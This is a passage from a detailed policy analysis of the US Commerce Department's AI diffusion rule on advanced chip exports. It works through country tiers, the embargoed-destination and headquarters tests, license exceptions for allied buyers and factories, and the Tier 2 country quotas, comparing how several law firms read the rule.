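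This is a good answer about quantities in the first few years, but a weaker one about large single projects, because the seventeen countries could not pool their quotas. A Polish plan for a cluster of 80,000 H100s could not have used Malta's unused allowance. The answer also doesn't address resentment, which Egan thought mattered in its own right. Harithas at CSIS explained the complaint by saying that telling a country it may not try is very different from telling it that it was never going to win.

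If Portugal was never going to fill its quota, it is not clear what the United States gained by imposing one. BIS was most likely thinking of foreign companies. With Portugal in Tier 1, any company from an allied country could have built a cluster of unlimited size there, whatever the local demand. But the same is true of Spain, so this explains the quota only if Portugal's controls were worse than Spain's, and BIS published nothing on that.

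Several critics wanted BIS to keep the tiers but change which countries were in Tier 1. *Trump Should Support European AI Allies*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, urged the new administration to use the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 to announce that it would promote Poland and the Baltic states. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025) instead preferred agreements with individual governments to any system of tiers. It complained that "optics, not facts" had driven the selection and pointed to Portugal's exclusion.

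### How a country could move up

The rule contained no procedure for joining Tier 1. BIS did not invite applications, set conditions for admission or promise to review the list at fixed intervals, though it promised to review the quotas every year.

The obstacle to adding Poland was more political than legal. The list was a supplement to a regulation, so BIS could have added Poland by publishing an amendment, without the usual public consultation, from which export control rules are exempt. But the Polish government had no statement of what it would have to do to be added.

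If a government assured the United States that it would protect advanced chips in line with American security interests, BIS could list the country in paragraph (b) of the supplement and raise its quota by up to 100 percent. The State and Commerce Departments would lead the negotiations. A company that wanted more chips than the quota allowed could also start the process by saying so in its license application and naming the foreign officials BIS should contact. When BIS issued the rule, paragraph (b) listed no countries.

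The rule mentions only chip protection as the subject of these assurances. Defense One (2025) reported broader terms, under which countries would align their policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with US policy.

A country in paragraph (b) would still have been in Tier 2. Its buyers would have needed licenses for large orders, and its companies could not have applied for the universal authorization. India might have used up 50,000 H100s quickly, so a doubled quota was worth negotiating for. It was worth very little to Portugal or Estonia, which were unlikely to reach the original limit. They objected to their lower standing, which the rule gave them no way to improve.

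Heim, who was broadly sympathetic to the rule, called Tier 1 "a bit too rigid" and wanted the government to state the conditions for joining. Egan expected countries to move between the upper two tiers anyway, through bilateral talks that covered trade as well as chip controls, and this may well have been the plan. The White House promised partner nations "clarity" about how they could benefit from AI in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But officials had a reason to be vague about how countries could join Tier 1, because publishing conditions would put the United States under pressure to admit every country that met them, including ones from which it wanted something more.

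In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment proposed a compromise in which any replacement rule would say that countries could be promoted to the top tier but would not specify the exact reforms required, so that American negotiators kept some room to bargain. It also recommended starting with a longer list that included Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and every member of the EU. The proposal on promotion seems right as far as bargaining goes. The United States wanted to use access to chips to persuade other governments to tighten their controls, and full access was the most valuable thing it could offer. By leaving promotion out of the rule, BIS gave a government like Poland's little reason to believe that better enforcement would earn it full access.

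## Embargoed destinations and the headquarters tests

BIS wrote a new list of countries for Tier 1, but for Tier 3 it used Country Group D:5, its existing list of countries under a US arms embargo, and added Macau. Exports of advanced AI chips to these places faced a presumption of denial, as did exports to any company headquartered in one of them, wherever the chips were going.

### The members in January 2025

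When the rule came out, Country Group D:5 had 23 members:

- In Africa: the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Libya, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Zimbabwe.
- In Asia: Afghanistan, Burma, Cambodia, China and North Korea.
- In the Middle East: Iran, Iraq, Lebanon and Syria.
- In Europe: Belarus and Russia.
- In Latin America and the Caribbean: Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua and Venezuela.

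China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. Macau has its own entry in the EAR and is not in D:5, so BIS had to name it separately.

Law firms published slightly different lists. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* leaves out Burma. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) includes Cyprus but leaves out Belarus and Nicaragua. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the correct total of 23 but names 24 countries because it includes Cyprus.

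The country table that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) last updated in November 2024 puts Belarus, Burma and Nicaragua in Country Group D:5 and leaves Cyprus out of Group D entirely. Under a note to the table, the State Department's list of arms embargoes prevails if the two differ, as they already had over Cyprus. According to BIS's *Conforming and Clarifying Changes to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2024), the State Department suspended the country's embargoed status from October 1, 2023, which in effect took it out of D:5 at once, but BIS's table still listed it there until May 30, 2024. The table also leaves Ethiopia out of Group D, though a careful exporter would still have checked the State Department's list.

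Yemen is perhaps the most surprising absence from the arms-embargo list, D:5. It is in Group D for other reasons, including missile technology, but because it is not in D:5, the diffusion rule put it in Tier 2 with Poland and India. A buyer in Yemen could in principle have received about 1,700 H100s a year under the exception for small orders, while a hospital in Haiti would have faced a presumption of denial for a single server. The arms-embargo list, like the other country groups that BIS borrowed in 2023, was a crude guide to who might misuse a large AI cluster, though it did include China, the country that mattered most.

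The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it was making "no changes to the strict rules" on chips for Tier 3 countries. These countries received no quota, and their data centers could not apply for validated-end-user status.

### Location, headquarters and ultimate parent

To find out whether the presumption of denial applied to an order, an exporter needed to know three things:

1. where the chips were going;
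2. where the company receiving them had its headquarters;
3. where that company's ultimate parent, at the top of the chain of ownership, had its headquarters.

If any of the three was in Tier 3, the presumption of denial applied. An order qualified for the exception for allied buyers only if all three were on the Tier 1 list. Most other orders needed a license, a data-center authorization or the exception for small orders.

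Suppose a cloud company in Hangzhou sets up a Malaysian subsidiary to run a data center in Johor. The location is in Tier 2, and the subsidiary may well have its head office in Kuala Lumpur, so the first two answers raise no problem. But the ultimate parent is in China, so officials would have started from a presumption of denial. The subsidiary could not have used the small-order exception even for one server, and having plenty of Malaysia's quota left would not have helped.

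The headquarters test had applied worldwide since 2023, and BIS also kept it for weaker chips. A Malaysian-owned company could import chips under entry 3A090.b without a license, but the Hangzhou company's subsidiary needed a license or, for some of these chips, a license exception that required notifying BIS first.

### Companies that fell under two clauses

The rule is harder to apply to companies with no connection to an embargoed country. Suppose an Emirati company had wanted 60,000 H100s for a data center near Paris, and a French company had wanted the same number for one near Mumbai. Neither could have used the exception for allies, because it required both the company's headquarters and the data center to be in allied countries. The French company could have sought a universal authorization. If both had applied for ordinary licenses instead, officials would have applied the review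 policy for advanced AI chips in § 742.6(b)(10)(iii) of the EAR.

Clause (A)(2) of that paragraph sets a presumption of approval for exports to a Tier 1 destination, or to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one. The Emirati application qualifies because the chips are going to France, and the French application qualifies because the company is French.

Clause (B) applies the country quotas to exports to a destination outside Tier 1, or to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside Tier 1. Both applications also meet this clause, the Emirati one because the company is headquartered outside Tier 1 and the French one because the chips are going to India. The January 2025 text has no provision on which clause prevails.

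This would not have mattered for most orders, because officials would also have presumed approval under clause (B) until the quota ran out. But 60,000 H100s come to about 950 million TPP, and the quota was 790 million. Officials would have presumed approval for the whole order under clause (A)(2), while under clause (B) at least 10,000 of the chips would have faced a policy of denial, and more if other buyers had already used part of the quota.

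Law firms read the paragraph in three ways. Perkins Coie applied the approval clause first and the quotas to "all other exports". Arnold & Porter (2025) and ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* likewise treated either a Tier 1 location or a Tier 1 headquarters as enough for a presumption of approval. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* sorted applications by destination alone. Gibson Dunn defined Tier 1 by location but excluded companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent outside Tier 1, which would put both data centers in Tier 2.

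| Reading | Emirati company in France | French company in India |
|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie, Arnold & Porter, ArentFox Schiff | Presumption of approval, no quota | Presumption of approval, no quota |
| Milbank | Presumption of approval, no quota | Presumption of approval up to India's quota |
| Gibson Dunn | Presumption of approval up to a quota | Presumption of approval up to India's quota |

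BIS's explanation, printed ahead of the legal text, only partly helps. It gives a presumption of approval to end users "headquartered or located" in Tier 1, which covers both companies. It then applies the quotas to end users whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside the allied countries, which covers the Emirati company but not the French one. But BIS's earlier summary of the rule describes the quotas as a policy for destinations, which would put the French company's chips under India's quota.

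The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) plan for counting chips is better evidence. BIS would add up the computing power licensed to each destination, and it explained in its published FAQ that chips licensed to a company without validated status would count against the host country's quota. France had no quota, so to cap the Emirati company's chips in Paris, BIS would have had to create one for France or count the chips against the Emirates' quota. The presumption of approval therefore seems the better reading in this case.

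India had a quota, and the same answer suggests that the French company's chips would have used it up. The more generous reading would also have undercut the universal authorization, under which companies accepted limits on how much computing power they placed in any one Tier 2 country. A French company would have had less reason to accept those limits if it could get uncapped licenses for India. Milbank's reading therefore fits the design of the rule best, although Perkins Coie's is at least as faithful to the wording. BIS never enforced the quotas, so it never had to choose a reading.

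The same loose drafting affected Chinese-owned companies. Read literally, clause (B) presumes approval for exports to any destination outside Tier 3, which would include the Hangzhou company's data center in Malaysia. But the explanation from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shows that it intended the presumption of denial to apply. In January 2026, BIS added a sentence giving priority to the policy for D:5 and Macau when an application falls under more than one policy. That settles the Malaysian case but not the other two, since neither involves an embargoed country.

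### What the tests could establish

Section 742.6(b)(10)(iii) doesn't define "headquartered". This hardly matters for a company whose registration, managers and staff are all in Shenzhen, but the paragraph doesn't specify which location counts for a company registered in the Cayman Islands with its chief executive in Singapore and most of its engineers in Shenzhen.

The rule also doesn't define "ultimate parent company" or set an ownership threshold. A Chinese investor with 30 percent of a Malaysian data-center company probably isn't its parent but may still have considerable influence over it. A joint venture split equally between a Chinese and a Malaysian company is even harder to classify. BIS was more careful in the rule's exception for chip manufacturing, which excluded companies that a foreign government wholly owned "or otherwise controlled".

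A company's headquarters and its ultimate parent can also be in different tiers. The approval clause is met if the headquarters or the ultimate parent is in a qualifying country, so a company with its head office in Dublin and an ultimate parent in Abu Dhabi would have met it through Dublin, even for a data center in Mumbai. The same "or" makes the clause on embargoed countries stricter, because a headquarters or an ultimate parent in one of those countries is enough for a presumption of denial.

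Exporters had to do much of the checking. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises them to identify a customer's ultimate beneficial owners rather than rely on where the customer operates. This is sound advice, but a server distributor has limited means of tracing ownership through a private fund or a chain of holding companies in several countries. BIS could itself request ownership records from data centers seeking validated status.

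Officials can know who owns a buyer without knowing what it will do with the chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes two gaps that predated the rule. Chinese companies could obtain chips through third parties, some of them not Chinese, or rent time in foreign data centers that had bought their chips legally. A headquarters test can't detect an independent intermediary. The diffusion rule addressed that problem through the worldwide license requirement. CSIS judged that the diffusion rule and a companion rule on chip factories together closed most of the gaps.

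Renting was the larger weakness, because the test still depended on who received the chips, not on who used them. Under the exception for small orders, the buyer certified that it would not pass the chips on to prohibited users, but the certification did not cover renting out computing time. Gibson Dunn, which saw closing this loophole as a main purpose of the rule, therefore overstated the rule's reach when it wrote that the license exceptions depended on buyers not renting to Tier 3 customers. Until November 2026, BIS did not require a license for chips going to data centers that give companies from embargoed countries large amounts of remote access.

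The headquarters test was still worth having because, without it, China's largest cloud companies could have bought chips in Malaysia on the same terms as a local company. They had the money and customers to fill big data centers abroad, and they could hardly hide who owned them.

### Changes since January 2025

In 2023 BIS put the headquarters test in a section on prohibited end users. For the more powerful chips, the diffusion rule moved the test into its new worldwide license requirement. So when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, there was some understandable confusion about whether the headquarters test still applied.

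BIS answered more than a year later, in guidance dated May 31, 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, the guidance confirmed that exporters still needed licenses to send advanced AI chips to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there, wherever those companies operated. The promise not to enforce the rule covered only transactions that did not involve such companies. BIS added that, for the time being, the guidance did not require genuine data-center operators to stop using or servicing chips.

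Membership of the group has changed once. The State Department removed Cambodia from its list of arms embargoes in November 2025, and BIS's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) removed it from D:5 from February 3, 2026. The other 22 members remained in August 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Because the headquarters test also uses D:5, Cambodia's removal changed the terms on which Cambodian-owned companies could buy AI chips anywhere in the world.

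At the end of 2026, an exporter would not normally need a license for the Emirati company's data center in France or the French company's in India. An exporter does need one for the Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia because of its ownership and, since November 2026, also because of its location.

The largest change is the case-by-case review that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in January 2026 for chips up to roughly the class of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It applies to users in China and Macau but not to those in the other D:5 countries. Case-by-case review carries no presumption either way, and an applicant must meet several conditions to get it:

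- American customers must have enough supply, and the exports must not delay their orders.
- The exports must not divert factory capacity from chips of a similar or more advanced class for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed half of what American customers have received for use in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must check the chips' performance, though it may test a sample from each batch.
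- The buyer must screen its customers to keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely.

The applicant must also list remote users who are based in, or have owners in, eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS expected the policy to add about 100 applications a year. Chips made abroad must enter the United States first. The importer pays a 25 percent duty on them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

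Unlike the 2025 quotas, the limit of one half rises with American sales. If American customers had received 400,000 H200s, up to 200,000 could go to China and Macau, assuming officials approved the licenses. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so that would be about four times the diffusion rule's quota for Poland or India through 2027.

BIS did not relax the headquarters test to match. A Chinese cloud company can now ask officials to consider an order of H200s for Shanghai on its merits, but the same order for its data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. The test was meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips abroad that they could not get at home. For chips of this class, it now makes their foreign data centers harder to supply than their domestic ones.

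## License exceptions for allied buyers, chip manufacture and weaker chips

Without exceptions, BIS's worldwide license requirement would have covered servers ordered by a German company for Munich and chips sent to a Malaysian factory to be mounted on circuit boards. BIS had little wish to review such shipments, so it created two license exceptions, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) for allied buyers and Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) for factories. For chips outside the data-center market, it adapted two existing exceptions, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) and Notified Advanced Computing (NAC).

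### Allied buyers

License Exception AIA (§ 740.27 of the EAR) let exporters send any number of advanced AI chips to a buyer in a Tier 1 country, as long as the buyer and its ultimate parent were both headquartered in Tier 1 countries. A buyer whose ultimate parent was headquartered elsewhere did not qualify, although the summary table in Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) treats the two headquarters conditions as alternatives.

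The exporter had to take these steps:

1. Tell the owner of the chips which control entry each item fell under.
2. Get a signed certification from the owner, once and not for every order.
3. File the certification with BIS before the first shipment, if the buyer was a large one.
4. State in writing with each shipment that the goods were traveling under AIA.

The exception did not require BIS approval. In the certification, the owner agreed that, without BIS's permission, it would not pass the chips to users or uses that the EAR prohibit, send them to anyone based or located outside Tier 1, or rent computing to such outsiders for training models above the threshold for controlled model weights.

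The limit on renting would not have affected most cloud business. A Brazilian company could have run a chatbot on a French owner's H100s, or trained a medium-sized model on them. But the Bureau of Industry and Security described the limit in two ways. Its explanation refers to access "sufficient to train" a controlled model, while the certification that owners would have signed refers to access "for training" one. The first wording depends on how much computing the owner is renting out, which it knows, but the second depends on what the customer is doing, which the owner may not know.

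The duty to file the certification with BIS began at 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s (2,000 eight-chip servers), but § 740.27 is badly drafted. One sentence requires the exporter to submit the certification whatever the size of the order, and a later one limits the duty to buyers receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP. The exporter had to file before its first shipment, but a buyer might not reach that total until years later. BIS didn't specify the period over which to add up deliveries, or whether to include chips from other suppliers. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) applies the figure to the items "intended for the shipment", which would let a large buyer avoid the filing by splitting its order. A careful exporter would probably have filed for any customer that might become large.

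BIS would have learned little even from the certifications it received. The form has fields for the owner's name, a general description of the goods and a signature, but none for the number of chips or the address of the data center. Companies exporting from the United States enter a code for the license exception in the government's export filing system, and the notice *New BIS License Types C73* (2025) introduced codes for AIA and ACM two weeks after the rule came out. But H100s shipped directly from Taiwan to Germany never pass through the United States, so no one files an American export record for them. BIS would have had to ask the companies for their own records. This is odd for a rule meant partly to show officials where large shipments went, although BIS worried least about shipments to Tier 1.

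AIA was also the only exception for controlled model weights, and the buyer's location mattered less for weights than for chips. A French company could have received weights at its own data center in Warsaw, even though an exporter could not have used AIA to send it chips there. The company would have had to store the weights in a facility that met three of the security requirements BIS wrote for authorized data centers. The owner's certification applied only to chips and computers.

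### Factories and warehouses

Most AI servers cross several borders before anyone uses them, and many of the factories that build them are in Tier 2 countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it intended the ACM exception "to minimize the impact of this rule on supply chains".

Under License Exception ACM (§ 740.28), an exporter could send chips and computers to a private company for development, production or storage before delivery to the final user. The company had to be outside Tier 3, and neither it nor its ultimate parent could be headquartered in a Tier 3 country. The finished goods also had to be for customers outside Tier 3, unless BIS had otherwise authorized the sale. A Chinese-owned assembler with a plant in Mexico therefore could not have received H100s under ACM, even to build servers for American customers.

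The exception set no limit on quantity and required no certification or report to BIS. Exporters had to keep records of how many controlled items entered and left each facility, and update them at least every six months. Covington assigns this duty to the company running the factory, but § 740.28 assigns it to exporters, reexporters and those making transfers within a country. In practice both would have needed the records, because a factory that ships finished goods abroad is itself an exporter or reexporter.

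Shipments under ACM did not count toward the country quotas. Otherwise, a Malaysian plant that built about 6,200 eight-chip H100 servers would have used up Malaysia's whole allocation through 2027, even if every server left the country.

BIS also wrote that a company could not use ACM if the "ultimate end use" was training an AI model. This ban appears in BIS's explanation and not in § 740.28, which has much the same effect because it permits only development, production and storage. The word "ultimate" matters to assemblers, who test finished servers by running heavy workloads on them, sometimes including a short training run. Such a test is part of production, so ACM should have covered it. It is much less clear whether ACM covered a chip designer in Israel that trains models for weeks to see how a new processor performs, since that work is both development and training.

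### Which designers qualified

The day after the diffusion rule appeared in the Federal Register, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the AIA and ACM exceptions. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) allowed bare chips in entry 3A090.a to ship under either exception only if an approved or authorized company had designed them. BIS feared that a designer working for a Chinese buyer could understate a chip's performance to the factory making it and then divert the chips.

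BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cerebras. Other designers could count as authorized if they were based in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, had no headquarters or parent in Tier 3, and gave the chip factory information about themselves, which the factory would report to BIS each quarter. After April 13, 2026, they would also need to have applied for approved status, and their authorization would end 180 days after they applied.

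This condition would have had little effect on established designers, but it was awkward for startups in Israel and Singapore, which are in neither of the two country groups. A new designer there could not have moved its AI chips under either exception until BIS had approved the company. The condition did not apply to computers under 4A090.a, so it mattered most in the early stages of manufacture, where BIS saw the risk.

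The same rule required chip factories, and companies that package and test chips for others, to presume that practically any modern logic chip was an advanced AI chip until they had evidence that it wasn't. That evidence could be a data sheet from an approved or authorized designer, or a count of the transistors in the packaged chip. For example, a factory that packaged the chip itself outside Tier 3 could overcome the presumption by attesting that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A company that designed only ordinary processors could therefore have had to deal with the AI chip rules.

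### One server's route from Taiwan

Suppose TSMC makes eight H100s in Taiwan. A Taiwanese contract manufacturer mounts them on a board at its plant in Penang, Malaysia, and builds the board into a server at its factory in Guadalajara, Mexico.

The foreign direct product rule brings the chips under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) as soon as TSMC makes them. The exporter could not have used License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) for the shipment to Penang, because the plant is in Tier 2 even though its owner is from Tier 1. It could have used License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), because the manufacturer is private, the plant is outside Tier 3, and Nvidia is an approved designer. The exporter would have recorded eight chips entering the plant.

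The Penang plant would then have used ACM to send the board to Mexico, and would have recorded eight chips leaving. In Guadalajara the manufacturer would have added the rest of the server. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) lists some of the ordinary semiconductors involved, such as power chips, input-output controllers and converters between analog and digital signals. ACM would also have let the manufacturer store the finished server in a warehouse until delivery.

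ACM did not cover delivery to the buyer who would run the server. For that delivery, the buyer's location and ownership determined what the exporter needed, as the table shows.

| Buyer of the finished server | Authorization for the last leg |
|---|---|
| American company in Texas | None, because a shipment into the United States is not an export or a reexport |
| German company in Germany | AIA, with the certification |
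| Emirati-owned company in Germany | The exception for small orders, or a license |
| Polish company in Poland | The exception for small orders, a license that counts toward Poland's quota, or validated-end-user status |
| Mexican company in Mexico | A license that counts toward Mexico's quota, or validated-end-user status |
| Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | A license, with a presumption of denial |

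The exception for small orders did not cover transfers within a country. A manufacturer in Guadalajara, Mexico, could have used it to send one server to Warsaw, but not to sell the same server to a company in Guadalajara. That company would have found it easier to buy a server built in Malaysia. BIS gave no reason for excluding domestic transfers, and it may not have considered buyers near an assembly plant.

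### Government-controlled manufacturers

BIS limited ACM to a "private sector end user", meaning either an individual not acting for a non-US government or a commercial firm that no non-US government wholly owned or otherwise controlled. BIS set no percentage for control, so a company with a large state shareholder would have had to judge for itself whether it qualified.

BIS didn't explain the exclusion. The most likely reason is that ACM involved so few checks. A private assembler has little use for thousands of AI chips except to resell them, and its customers will complain if the servers don't arrive. A government that controls a factory might want to keep some of the chips for its own data centers or its military, and could do so without a sale that an exporter would notice. A government could also pressure a private factory, but that would be harder to hide.

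The exclusion mattered most for plants in Tier 2. AIA had no private-sector condition, so a manufacturer controlled by the French state could still have received chips at a plant in France. AIA did not cover the Gulf, where governments own many of the large industrial companies. For example, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up an electronics manufacturer, Alat, in 2024. If Alat had wanted to assemble AI servers in Riyadh, its suppliers would have needed licenses for any order too big for the small-order exception. Those licenses would have counted toward the Saudi quota even if Alat had exported every server.

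Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, owns most of the shares in GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer. If that stake amounts to control, GlobalFoundries was not a private-sector company under § 740.28 and could not have received chips under ACM. It might not have qualified for AIA at its plant in Dresden either, since its ultimate parent would be in Tier 2. Any such exclusion was perhaps accidental, since BIS included GlobalFoundries on a list of 24 companies that it trusted to package chips and report their transistor counts. The practical effect would probably have been small, because GlobalFoundries doesn't make chips in the H100's class.

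### Gaming cards and other weaker chips

License exceptions ACA and NAC, both in § 740.8, cover chips that exceed the AI thresholds but that hardly anyone buys for AI data centers. One example is Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, which has a TPP of about 5,300 and so falls under 3A090.a. The exceptions also cover the weaker chips in 3A090.b, including those made for data centers. An H100 qualifies for neither exception, because Nvidia designs and markets it for data centers and it is far above the 3A090.a threshold.

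The two exceptions began as one, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) split in April 2024 according to whether the exporter had to notify officials. ACA, which required no notice, applied until 2025 to Country Groups D:1 and D:4, excluding Tier 3 destinations and companies based in them. The new worldwide license requirement would have covered even an RTX 4090 shipped to a shop in Toronto or Warsaw. BIS therefore extended ACA to "any destination worldwide", still excluding Tier 3 and companies based there. The exporter needed no certification from the buyer, and sales did not count toward a quota.

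ACA eligibility depended on how the manufacturer designed and marketed a chip, not on how the buyer used it, so a company in Tier 2 could have filled a data hall with gaming cards and trained models on them, though less efficiently than with H100s. BIS seems to have accepted this to keep consumer electronics out of the licensing system.

For Tier 3, and for companies based there wherever they operated, exporters had to use NAC. They had to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping, through the same online system that handles license applications. BIS already asked for the chip's TPP, its performance density and a data sheet. In the diffusion rule it added questions about:

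- every license and NAC approval for the same user in the past 12 months;
- the chip's memory bandwidth;
- whether the chips would go into a computing cluster, how powerful the cluster would be, and who would use it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also published what officials looked for when reviewing a notification. They checked for ties to military or intelligence organizations, and whether a chip's TPP exceeded 2,800 or its memory bandwidth exceeded 1,000 gigabytes per second. The RTX 4090 exceeds both figures, though it only slightly exceeds the bandwidth figure. Officials also treated a sample or a single workstation differently from chips for a data center.

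Despite its name, NAC was therefore closer to a fast license application than to a notice. BIS wrote of officials "approving" notifications, and expected the extra questions to let them approve more at the first review. An exporter whose notification was not approved was unlikely to get a license instead, because an application for the same chips would have faced a presumption of denial. NAC still matters for Chinese-owned companies abroad. According to Crowell & Moring, when BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the headquarters test still applied to these companies, it allowed for the exceptions that the EAR provide for them.

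### How industry and its lawyers judged the exceptions

Law firms mostly thought the exceptions would do what BIS intended. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) says that exporters could use the exceptions and the data-center authorizations to "overcome" the global license requirement. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the exceptions let transactions that pose no national security risk go ahead, and Hogan Lovells saw them as relief for supply chains and trade with allies. Gibson Dunn expected Tier 1 countries to keep almost unrestricted access to chips, but advised companies to start early on the procedures they would need to qualify.

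The firms wrote before any exporter had to comply with the rule, in most cases within weeks of its release. Some of their descriptions closely follow BIS's wording. Overall, the descriptions are good evidence that an exporter with competent lawyers could have found an exception for an ordinary allied sale, but weaker evidence about a factory moving thousands of parts a day. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) called the rule "a complicated piece of economic rulemaking".

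Chip makers put much more emphasis on that complexity. In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, urged BIS to "rethink" the rule. It argued that the controls were so complicated and far-reaching that they would damage the industry's ability to compete abroad, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The association's list of the parts in a server helps explain why companies that make no AI chips cared. When Nvidia loses a sale, the companies that make the server's power chips and controllers lose one too. An exception for factories could not have solved that problem, because the quotas limited how many servers the final buyers could order.

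In its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, asked the new Commerce Secretary to go ahead with some "positive aspects" of the rule, including AIA, ACM and the changes to ACA and NAC. It also asked for more flexibility on small purchases and a more permissive system for allies. This is fairly strong evidence that the exceptions were useful, since TechNet's members had good reason to complain about them. But the companies may still have preferred the old arrangement, under which most of these shipments needed no exception.

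AIA lost most of its purpose when BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide license requirement. The eCFR, the official online edition of the regulations, still included it in August 2026 (*License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*), but an exporter did not need it to send H100s to a German company in Munich.

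## The cap on each Tier 2 country through 2027

Officials would presume approval of ordinary license applications until BIS had licensed 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s, to a Tier 2 country. After that, they would apply a policy of denial. This quota, which BIS called a country allocation, was the same for every Tier 2 country and covered 2025 through 2027 combined.

### From purchase order to license

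Exporters applied through the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) online system, with a separate application for each country. They had to add up the TPP of all the chips in each item and attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract. BIS wanted the order to show the quantity being sold, and would generally license no more than that.

BIS had good reason to insist on firm orders, because a license used up quota as soon as BIS issued it. Without that requirement, a distributor with no customers could have applied for 30,000 H100s and shut out its competitors. A buyer could protect itself against a refusal by making the order contingent on the license, but if BIS approved the license, the buyer had to take the chips unless the contract let it cancel.

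BIS licenses normally last four years, but these would generally last one. An exporter that needed longer could request a longer term in the application or seek an extension later. A company building a data center in stages, with 10,000 H100s installed each year for three years, could have applied each year and risked the quota running out before the third, or asked at the start for a longer license covering all 30,000.

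Once a country's quota ran out, the regulation applied a "policy of denial", which Perkins Coie took to mean that BIS would refuse the application. ArentFox Schiff describes this as a presumption of denial, which is less strict. CSIS slightly overstates the restriction when it writes that a country could import no more chips until after 2027, because small orders and deliveries to validated companies could have continued.

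### What BIS would count

Several large categories of chips fell outside the quota, as the table shows.

| Chips in a Tier 2 country | Counted toward its quota? |
|---|---|
| Licensed to a company without validated status | Yes |
| Exported to the country before 2025 | No |
| Delivered under the small-order exception | No |
| Sent to a factory or warehouse under ACM | No |
| Delivered to a universal or national validated end user | No |
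| Lost, damaged, failed, relocated or resold after licensing | No longer, according to BIS's explanation; the regulation has no such provision |

Small orders "do not count against national chip caps", according to the White House description of the rule, which the consulting firm ML Strategies quotes. The regulation has the same effect because BIS would count only licensed chips toward a country's cap, and small orders needed no license.

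Resold chips would have been removed from the first buyer's total to avoid counting them twice. If a Polish company sold its servers to another Polish company, the computing power would stay in Poland, but the resale would usually have needed its own license, and BIS would have counted the chips again under that license.

A similar problem arises when a company gains validated status after buying chips under ordinary licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not explain in its FAQ whether those chips would stop counting toward the national quota. The chips probably should have stopped counting, because the company's own allocation covered everything it had installed in the country, including earlier purchases.

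### Six buyers in turn

Suppose the rule had stayed in force and six buyers had ordered H100s for data centers in Poland. The amounts are in millions of TPP.

| Date | Buyer and order | Outcome | TPP counted | Quota left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Polish cloud company, 20,000 | Licensed | 317 | 473 |
| September 2025 | Polish university, 1,500 | Small-order exception | 0 | 473 |
| January 2026 | Indian cloud company, 25,000 | Licensed | 396 | 78 |
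| March 2026 | American cloud company, 30,000 | Universal authorization | 0 | 78 |
| June 2026 | Polish bank, 8,000 | Licensed for 4,896 | 78 | Almost none |
| January 2027 | Polish AI startup, 3,000 | Policy of denial | 0 | Almost none |

By the time the bank applied, the quota had room for only 612 eight-chip servers. BIS did not specify whether it would trim or refuse an order that crossed the limit. The table assumes that BIS would trim it.

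The Polish startup wanted far fewer chips than the Indian company, but it applied too late. It could still have bought about 1,700 H100s that year under the small-order exception. To get the rest, it would have had to seek validated status or wait for a new allocation. The Polish government could not have helped by reserving part of the quota for universities or local firms, because the rule gave it no say in who received licenses.

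An application used up quota only when BIS approved it, and BIS did not promise to decide applications in the order they arrived. If officials needed months to trace the bank's shareholders, a buyer with a simpler ownership structure could have applied later and still been licensed first.

The quota covered all three years together, so a country could have used it up in the first few months, as CSIS pointed out. This gave buyers a reason to hurry. Releasing about 263 million TPP a year would have left some of the quota for later buyers, but it would also have limited any single buyer to about 16,600 H100s in the first year.

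### Installed base or running total

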